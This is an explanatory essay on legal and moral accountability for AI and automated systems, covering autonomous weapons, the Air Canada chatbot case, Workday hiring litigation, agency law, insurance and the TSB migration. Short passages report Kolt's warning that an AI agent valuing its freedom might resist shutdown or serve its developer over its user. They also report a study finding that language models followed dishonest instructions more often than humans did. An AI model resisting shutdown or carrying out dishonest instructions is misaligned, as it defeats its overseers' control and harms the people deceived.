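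Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a middle position on whether the responsibility gap matters, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for autonomous systems if their use reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and meets a tolerance for failure set as low as is technically feasible.

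Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet established what reasonable care means for AI, the way engineers have for bridges. They also don't want engineers to set that standard alone. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what other doctors should have done. The problem is worse in war, because the people on the mountain road have no say in how much risk the other side's engineers consider tolerable.

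These replies cast doubt on Sparrow's sixth premise. Ordinary weapons also malfunction and kill people without anyone being at fault, so if one such death made a weapon impermissible, few weapons would be permissible. Sparrow could limit the premise to weapons that cause such deaths regularly. The case against autonomous weapons would then depend on evidence about how often they fail and how much care armies take.

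Obligations can also remain when nobody is culpable. The state could compensate the parents without convicting anyone, and the commander could owe them an explanation on the strict view of answerability that Baum and colleagues defend. But compensation alone may not change behaviour much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will have less reason to take care, and that a rich organisation can simply pay.

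### Command responsibility and state responsibility

The laws of war already have ways of holding people to account for killings they didn't carry out themselves. Under command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for crimes committed by subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets three main conditions for a military commander:

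- She had effective command or authority, and effective control, over the forces that committed the crimes, and the crimes resulted from her failure to control them properly.
- She knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.

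Command responsibility can't simply replace human oversight, because it depends on the commander's control and knowledge. If an army gives a commander a weapon she can't understand or stop, she has a defence. The doctrine also fits drones badly because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone has no criminal intent. Lawyers could extend it to machines by analogy, but they would still have to show that the commander had effective control.

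Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with a crime of her own. Convicting her would be hard if she was reckless but didn't mean to kill civilians, because the court generally requires intent and knowledge. So a commander who knowingly risks civilian deaths by using an unpredictable drone may deserve moral blame and still escape conviction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue more generally that criminal responsibility requires more than causal control, and that convicting people who lacked the necessary control would be unfair as well as difficult.

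Still, accountability under a "should have known" standard gives a commander a reason to demand test results before anyone launches a weapon, because she can't count on ignorance to protect her if she never asked for them.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for breaches where appropriate. The programmers' knowledge and the commander's decision could both count against the state, even though none of them knew all the relevant facts.

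Someone must still show that the state broke a rule. The laws of war don't prohibit every attack that kills civilians. Whether an attack was lawful depends partly on whether the attacker took feasible precautions, so what the army could have known and prevented matters here too. The parents also need a court that can hear their claim. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2012 it ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes. Unless their own government takes up the case, the parents may have to rely on whatever the state that launched the drone chooses to pay.

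### The US directive and the UN talks

US policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a drone, even if she can't influence it afterwards, and the word "appropriate" leaves the department to decide how much judgment is enough.

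Other parts of the directive come closer to tracking. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further instructions. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Green wants a similar review for government algorithms, but under the directive the department reviews its own weapons.

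International talks have produced no binding rules. On 21 November 2026, a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

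WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in committee the month before.

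The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons would address many of the cases that create the responsibility gap, because armies couldn't lawfully use a weapon whose effects no commander could foresee. States would still need a way to check whether others were complying. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. A News adds that procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention.

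## An airline's chatbot: answering for a system nobody was watching

Blaming a person for what a machine did normally requires showing that they could have known of the danger and prevented it. A claim for compensation can succeed with much less proof. When an Air Canada chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about a fare, a tribunal made the airline pay without asking whether any employee had seen the answer or could have corrected it.

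The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline wouldn't consider requests made after the journey.

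Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the reduction well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and many accounts of the case attribute that claim to the airline itself. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

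Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- **A misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page.
- **Negligence.** Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance.** Customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.
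- **Damage.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (He made two small slips in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. On his own method the damages should have been C$670.88.)

His finding of negligence rests on very little evidence. Air Canada did not tell him what kind of chatbot it was or how it had been tested, so he inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. An airline with good testing records might win a similar case, or at least make a tribunal decide how much testing is enough. On a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental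 step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

Having a person oversee each conversation would have defeated the purpose of the chatbot. Comparing its answers on refunds with the website before launch would have taken little effort and would probably have caught the error. Liability gives the airline a reason to make that comparison, but a weak one if few customers are willing to spend 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars.

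### Four routes to the company

Negligence is one of several ways the law can hold an organisation responsible for what a machine does. The details vary by country, but the main differences between them are as follows.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Does the quality of oversight matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the harm | Yes, because good testing and supervision are a defence |
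| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job | No, a careful employer still pays |
| Agency law | The agent acted with the principal's authority, or the principal later approved the act | Not under this rule, but a principal can also be liable for negligent selection, training or supervision |
| Strict liability | The activity or product caused the harm and, for a product, usually that it was defective | Much less, though the means of control can affect whether a design counts as defective |

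If a call-centre employee had carelessly given Moffatt the same answer, Air Canada would have been vicariously liable however well it had trained the employee. Vicarious liability doesn't obviously work for a chatbot, because a chatbot isn't a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong for the airline to answer for. Agency law has the same difficulty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. Rivers avoided the issue by treating the chatbot as part of the website.

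Contract law dealt with the problem earlier. A Connecticut statute allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms or knew what the agents were doing. Strict liability also avoids the problem, since a product can be defective without being a person, but it often covers only some kinds of damage. Europe's revised product liability rules, for instance, wouldn't have covered Moffatt's purely financial loss.

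### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal rules depend on what the defendant intended or knew, which makes them hard to apply to software. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose someone asks a language model which crimes a senator has committed, and it invents a list. The model had no intentions, and its developer never saw the list. On a literal reading of the rule, the senator would lose, although a newspaper that knowingly printed the same false claims would have to pay damages.

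*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways around this. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could judge the people who design and use the program by an objective standard, such as whether they took reasonable care. Either way, humans and companies are liable, and nobody gets a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

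For the senator's case, the proposal compares the model to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. The developer would have to choose training material with reasonable care, filter harmful output, test the model and keep updating it. It would also have to warn users, but a warning wouldn't excuse a bad design. Someone who published the list would still be subject to ordinary defamation law, and someone who wrote the prompt to get damaging material, true or not, would count as acting with malice.

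One objection is that the intent requirement exists to protect free speech, because people who fear lawsuits keep quiet about things that are true. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. That is true, but a developer worried about defamation suits could make its model refuse to discuss any politician's criminal record, including real convictions. A standard of reasonable care reduces this danger because it doesn't require perfection, but courts would still have to weigh the information lost through such refusals when deciding what is reasonable.

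Under this approach, much of the oversight described in earlier sections becomes evidence in a lawsuit. A court would ask how the company trained, tested and supervised the system, and the company would pay damages if it had done these things badly.

### Where principal-agent law fits and where it fails

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks how far AI agents can be compared with human agents. He considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. This raises problems familiar from human agents. The user doesn't know everything the agent knows, and hasn't said which methods are off limits. The agent might serve its developer's commercial interests as well as the user's. It might also delegate some of the work, which agency law normally forbids unless the principal has consented or there is an emergency.

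The comparison fails for the usual methods of controlling agents. A salesperson works harder for a commission, but an AI agent doesn't respond to money unless someone designs it to. An agent designed that way may put its own earnings ahead of the user's, which is the conflict that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also have nothing to do with motives. Air Canada's chatbot didn't mislead Moffatt for gain, and a commission wouldn't have made its answer about the refund policy correct.

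Monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Kolt points out that an AI agent may act faster and on a larger scale than a person can follow. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways.

Kolt also warns against copying the law's rules on liability. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agents less. He would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. This would remove the incentive to control agents less, but it could make a rich company pay for harm that a poorer one was better placed to prevent, unless courts weigh both parts of the test.

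Another rule that may not carry over well to AI agents is that principals answer only for foreseeable harm. Kolt questions whether it suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. Dropping it would bring the law close to strict liability, and a florist who used an agent to order stock might then owe damages for harm no florist could have foreseen. Such liability seems easier to justify for the developer, who can test the agent, than for the florist.

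*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) concludes more modestly that agency law is useful as a list of harms to avoid, but that courts shouldn't apply it directly to AI agents, which are fundamentally software. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that this debate relies on the common law and neglects other legal traditions.

### Workday and California's new rule

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), the court applied the idea of an agent to the company that makes the AI software, rather than to the software itself. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

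In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Delegating that function doesn't free an employer from liability, and the agent can be liable too. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains that she distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email systems, to which employers delegate no responsibility. Greater automation therefore increased the vendor's exposure to liability, whereas Kolt worries that greater autonomy will reduce the principal's.

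On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of an amended complaint go ahead, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. The company told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools are designed "with human oversight at their core".

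Human oversight serves here as a defence to liability. If recruiters make the decisions, Workday looks less like an agent and more like a seller of spreadsheets, and the applicants should perhaps have sued the employers. The defence is much weaker if recruiters accept the tool's rankings without looking further. Settling this requires evidence of what recruiters do with the rankings. Green wants public agencies to gather this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

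California has barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

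The law removes an excuse without creating new liability, so a claimant in Moffatt's position would still have to prove negligence. A developer can no longer argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent would do. When a system is unpredictable, these arguments are similar, and courts will have to distinguish them. Connecticut has a narrower rule. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 employers there can't use AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

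### When the harm is bigger than the company

All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. Air Canada can afford C$812.02, but a company can lose no more than it owns, so one whose mistakes could lead to claims larger than that has less reason to prevent them.

Suppose an AI developer has $2 billion in assets and a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2 percent.

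| | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | 0.2% × $10 billion = $20 million | $80 million |
| The developer | 1% × $2 billion = $20 million | 0.2% × $2 billion = $4 million | $16 million |

Society would gain $30 million on balance if the developer took the precaution, but the developer would lose $34 million. If the developer cares only about money, it won't take the precaution. Raising the damages to $20 billion wouldn't change that decision, because the developer would still lose only $2 billion.

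These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes all reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution is therefore worth slightly more to the developer, saving it the whole $20 million, but that is still far less than the precaution costs. The developer would need assets of $5 billion under negligence, or $6.25 billion under strict liability, for the precaution to pay for itself.

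Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the standard response is insurance. If the developer had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. The developer would save $80 million in premiums by spending $50 million on the precaution, so its interests would match society's.

It wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily, though. Without the precaution, it would pay a $100 million premium to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, and the rest of the premium would protect other people. A government would have to make the insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers.

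The insurer must also be able to tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will have even less reason to spend the $50 million, since the insurer now bears the loss. Claims records won't help much with rare disasters. Among 500 such systems, one would expect about five disasters without the precaution and one with it, but the insurer would see that difference only after the disasters had happened. So it would have to inspect the system and the company's safety practices, which would make it another overseer. It would also need enough money to pay its claims, especially if many customers rely on the same underlying model and that model fails for all of them at once.

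A regulator could order the precaution. That works regardless of the developer's assets, but the regulator has to know that the precaution exists and is worth the cost. Liability was attractive partly because it left this judgment to the company, which usually knows more about its own system.

### Harm that money can't undo or nobody can trace

Rivers set the damages to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the chatbot's mistake. Money can do that for an overpriced ticket, but not for Elaine Herzberg, whatever Uber paid her family. The threat of having to pay may still prevent some deaths by making companies more careful. But when harm is irreversible, there is a strong case for also having somebody who can stop the system, provided they have time to act.

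Liability also depends on victims being able to prove what happened. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* think this may be why there has been so little litigation.

Even applicants who know about the software may be unable to show that it caused their rejection. Suppose a biased tool raises the rejection rate for applicants over 40 from 50 to 60 percent. Out of every 100 such applicants, employers now reject 60, including ten they would not have rejected without the tool. A rejected applicant who knows only these figures can show a one in six chance of being among those ten. An ordinary negligence claim requires showing that the tool more likely than not caused the rejection, so none of the 60 can win one on this evidence, including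 the ten the tool harmed.

Discrimination law partly solves this by letting claimants rely on statistics about a group, so it matters whether they can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim for age discrimination against Workday, and more than 15,000 did. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked her to break up this group and to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants. Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. Lin plans to hold a hearing in March 2027. If Workday succeeds, the people who joined the age claim could still sue individually, but few would find it worth the cost.

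Better records would make causation easier to prove. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to log their own activities in detail, which is hard to do with human agents. The company usually holds the logs, so claimants would also need a right to see them.

### Could the AI agent answer for itself?

Because companies can be hard to hold accountable, one alternative is to ask the machine itself for an account. Cranefield and Oren consider what it would take for a software agent to participate in accountability by explaining its own conduct and demanding explanations from others.

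A better chatbot could do much of this. It could record where it found the 90-day rule, tell Moffatt which document it had relied on, and accept a correction so that the next customer got the right answer. Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, and to point out when circumstances beyond its control caused a failure.

Imposing consequences is the hard part. Unless designers made an AI agent value money or freedom, a fine or prison term would not punish it, just as scrapping a drone would not punish the drone. Kolt warns that an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. An operator can still withdraw an agent's permissions after it gives a poor account of its actions. This protects future customers whether or not the agent minds, but it doesn't compensate anyone.

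The law fines companies even though they have no feelings. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), explains this by arguing that nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders. Roman corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal rights all had people whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Some bank regulators build on this by requiring a named manager. An AI agent reverses the arrangement because it acts in the world without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for it.

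Lawmakers could make agents legal persons and give them assets to pay damages, but this would recreate the judgment-proof problem in an extreme form. If a company could make an agent with $10,000 liable in its place for the $10 billion harm, the precaution worth $80 million to society would be worth $80 to the agent.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that a court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute it to a developer or user, without deciding that the agent is a person. This would have been enough for Moffatt. It helps less with the case raised in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), in which huge numbers of agents make rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. In that case there may be no single wrongful act to attribute to anybody.

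## A bank's failed IT migration: making a named manager answer

When a company pays damages or a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, and the people whose decisions led to the harm may never have to explain them. UK regulators have tried to change this in banking by requiring each senior manager, since March 2016, to accept written responsibility for part of the business. The best-documented test of the idea is the failure of TSB's banking services in 2018. Ordinary faults in configuration, capacity and coding caused the failure, and AI wasn't involved. But TSB depended on a supplier's technology that its own leaders couldn't fully inspect, and a bank that buys an AI system is often in the same position.

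### The weekend TSB changed computers

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the platform with 85 subcontractors, none of which had a contract with TSB for the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, recorded in its *Final Notice* (2022) that no major UK bank had attempted a migration of this scale and complexity, and that SABIS had never managed UK subcontractors.

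TSB had several layers of oversight. The heads of its business areas assessed their own risks, a risk department challenged them, and internal auditors checked both. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. Some of these people found problems. In October 2017, executives reported that services already on the new platform, including cash machines and the mobile app, had suffered from defects that testing had missed and had recovered too slowly. That month, the board also heard that TSB still didn't understand the full risk of relying on SABIS.

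A few weeks before the move, SABIS proposed running a key test on one data centre, although the live system would use two at once. TSB's IT staff agreed informally, wrote nothing down and didn't tell the board, because they thought the decision was purely technical. After the move, configuration errors in the two centres made app and website sessions fail. The PRA says only that TSB lost a chance to find some of these errors, not that the full test would have caught them.

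The migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data moved correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million of the bank's 5.2 million customers. By Monday morning, returning to Lloyds's platform was practically impossible, so a stop button would not have helped. The last people who could have prevented the harm were the executives and directors who approved the move.

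TSB didn't return to normal until December. The Bank of England announced in December 2022 that TSB had paid customers £32.7 million in redress and that regulators had fined it £48.65 million. The PRA imposed £18.9 million of the fine, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, imposed the rest.

### One paragraph in a 972-page memo

The PRA also investigated Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS in Spain, so at TSB he was supervising the company he used to run. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) reconstructs what he knew in the last three weeks.

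On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm they were ready. The next day it sent Abarca a letter saying that some tests remained but that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. By then, three of the four had replied, and nearly all the assurances came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests. The fourth replied on 10 April, when the board was meeting to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds.

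On 17 April, in one paragraph of a 972-page memo, Abarca told the board that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers didn't include the confirmation letter. Abarca hadn't asked for an updated letter when the tests finished, or found out whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors said.

In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It started with 15 percent of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30 percent because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

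The case used all the main parts of the Senior Managers Regime:

- **Statement of responsibilities.** This document sets out what a manager answers for. Abarca's included designing and managing the migration, and TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. He couldn't say afterwards that SABIS was somebody else's job.
- **Reasonable steps.** A manager isn't guilty just because something went wrong. The PRA judged that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. Parliament had at first planned to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their firm's breaches, but it dropped this before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they didn't.
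- **Personal sanctions.** Regulators can fine managers, censure them publicly or ban them from the industry. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

Few cases in AI governance come this close to Bovens's full definition of accountability, because a named person had to explain himself to a regulator that could penalise him. The bank compensated customers, who gained nothing directly from his fine.

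### How delegation loses information

Economists would describe TSB's difficulty with principal-agent theory, which studies cases where one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more about it. The agent may also put in less effort without the principal noticing. In "Theory of the Firm" (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting costs into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and the loss that remains because neither works perfectly.

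TSB had a chain of such relationships. The board relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its subcontractors. Each assurance passed up the chain was more confident than the one before. The subcontractors said they were ready apart from certain tasks, SABIS said it felt comfortable, and Abarca said the confirmation could be relied upon. The directors saw only Abarca's paragraph, so they had no way of knowing how much doubt had been left out.

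Personal sanctions are meant to give the agent a reason to pass the doubt on, but the theory suggests that Abarca's fine was small. Suppose a manager thinks that skipping some checks will raise the chance of a serious failure by ten percentage points, and that every such failure leads to a fine of £81,620. The expected cost to him is £8,162, or about 1 percent of Abarca's income, and he may lose more than that by missing the deadline. A ban would cost him far more, and damage to his career might too, so the total deterrent is larger than the fine alone.

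Even when nobody hides anything, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980). At TSB, IT staff accepted the weaker test, executives set an ambitious timetable, and the bank publicly promised a new date almost a month before the board approved the plan for meeting it. Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge each person individually. That requires an investigation afterwards, and the PRA's took years. A statement of responsibilities makes such an investigation easier because it records in advance who was supposed to question each part of the work.

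Dan Davies describes a third way for responsibility to disappear. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he defines an accountability sink as an arrangement that separates the people affected by a decision from anyone who could change it. In one of his examples, staff of the Dutch airline KLM at Schiphol airport shredded 440 ground squirrels in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right documents. The staff were following instructions, and the people who had made the rules never had to deal with the squirrels. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

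Naming a manager removes an accountability sink only if the manager has the authority to act on what customers and staff report. The PRA chose a suitable person by this test, because Abarca had already been instrumental in postponing the migration once, in 2017. A call-centre worker who spent April 2018 apologising to customers could change nothing, and neither could most of the people a customer could reach. If a bank named a junior "head of AI" with no power to withdraw a system, the accountability sink would remain.

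### Directors who must find out

American company law developed a related duty through shareholders' lawsuits. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve allegations that it made illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to prevent the payments. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement and explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the Caremark duty applies to their directors.

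The Delaware Supreme Court restated the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously fail to monitor them. The directors must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

Courts do sometimes let such cases proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell had managers responsible for food safety, and government inspectors visited its plants. But according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject, and it didn't hear about test results that had alarmed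 management. The directors couldn't defend themselves by pointing out that people below them were monitoring food safety. In 2023 another Delaware court held that senior officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

In these cases, accountability includes oversight. A director doesn't have to inspect an ice-cream plant, but must answer for whether the board would hear about a contaminated one. The argument that accountability always comes too late is weaker here, because directors have a duty to arrange for someone to notice problems before any harm occurs.

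However, Caremark wouldn't have helped much with TSB. TSB's board received regular reports, heard from consultants and asked for written assurances, so a court would have been very unlikely to find bad faith. The UK's reasonable steps standard covers managers who had a system but used it poorly, which is probably the more common failure. Caremark also does little for the people harmed, because shareholders bring these claims on behalf of the company and any damages go to the company.

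### Has the UK regime changed conduct?

The TSB case is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. The regime had applied to Abarca for more than two years before the migration, and he had formally accepted responsibility for the migration, yet he didn't ask for a second letter. He was fined five years after it. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that the fine was the first enforcement action for breaking the conduct rules specific to senior managers, which had been in force for seven years. Regulators had fined the chief executive of Barclays in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but under rules that apply to bank staff generally. More cases were in preparation, and Macfarlanes, another law firm, cites FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022.

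A small number of fines doesn't prove that a rule has no effect, since a rule that everyone obeyed would produce none. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, a large majority of the firms and managers it surveyed said that behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence, because they were answering their own regulator and may be inclined to value a regime they had spent two years documenting their responsibilities for. A comparison between firms would be more convincing. The regime has covered banks since 2016, insurers since late 2018 and most other financial firms since a year after that, so researchers could check whether serious failures fell in each group after it joined. The Treasury has meanwhile decided that the regime costs too much to run, and in July 2025 it proposed reforms intended to halve the administrative burden while keeping senior managers personally accountable.

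### Does having to answer make people check?

Personal accountability can only prevent harm if people who expect to answer for a decision take more care over it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000). Students performed a simulated flight task in which they kept a target on course and watched a set of gauges. A computer announced when something needed attention and what to do about it, but it was sometimes wrong. The students could make an error of omission, by missing a problem that the computer hadn't announced, or an error of commission, by following its advice when the gauges contradicted it.

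The researchers told different groups of students that they would later have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed of response, or their tracking of the target. A control group did not have to justify anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds than the control group. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this effect.

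This supports the premise, provided people answer for the right thing. A bank that holds loan officers accountable for how many files they close shouldn't expect them to catch more of the computer's errors. The experiment also involved students, a short task and no punishment worse than an awkward interview. In an earlier study of commercial pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no difference. Pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people already.

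Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in "Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (1999) and concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. The Senior Managers Regime meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Accountability helps most when | Under the Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|
| People learn that they must answer before they form an opinion | Managers accept their responsibilities when they take the job |
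| They don't know what the audience wants to hear | Regulators publish their expectations, so managers can aim to look compliant |
| The audience cares about accuracy | The PRA cares about safety and soundness, which usually depends on accurate information |
| The audience judges how people decided, and not only the result | The test of reasonable steps concerns the process, but investigations tend to follow disasters |
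| The audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask | The regulator has clear authority but knows less about a firm's technology than the firm does |

When these conditions are missing, accountability can make judgment worse. People who know their audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and people who have already committed to a decision look for ways to justify it. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), people who expected to be judged on their decision process put less additional money into a failing product than those who expected to be judged on results. Abarca was in a similar situation in April 2018, with a project that had already missed one deadline.

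Paying more attention can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989) found that accountable people sometimes gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to consider everything. An anxious manager reading a 972-page memo could easily make the same mistake.

In "Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour" (2025), Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 12 to 16 percent when they could let a machine do the reporting and only had to tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy. In other experiments in the series, language models such as GPT-4o carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than human agents did.

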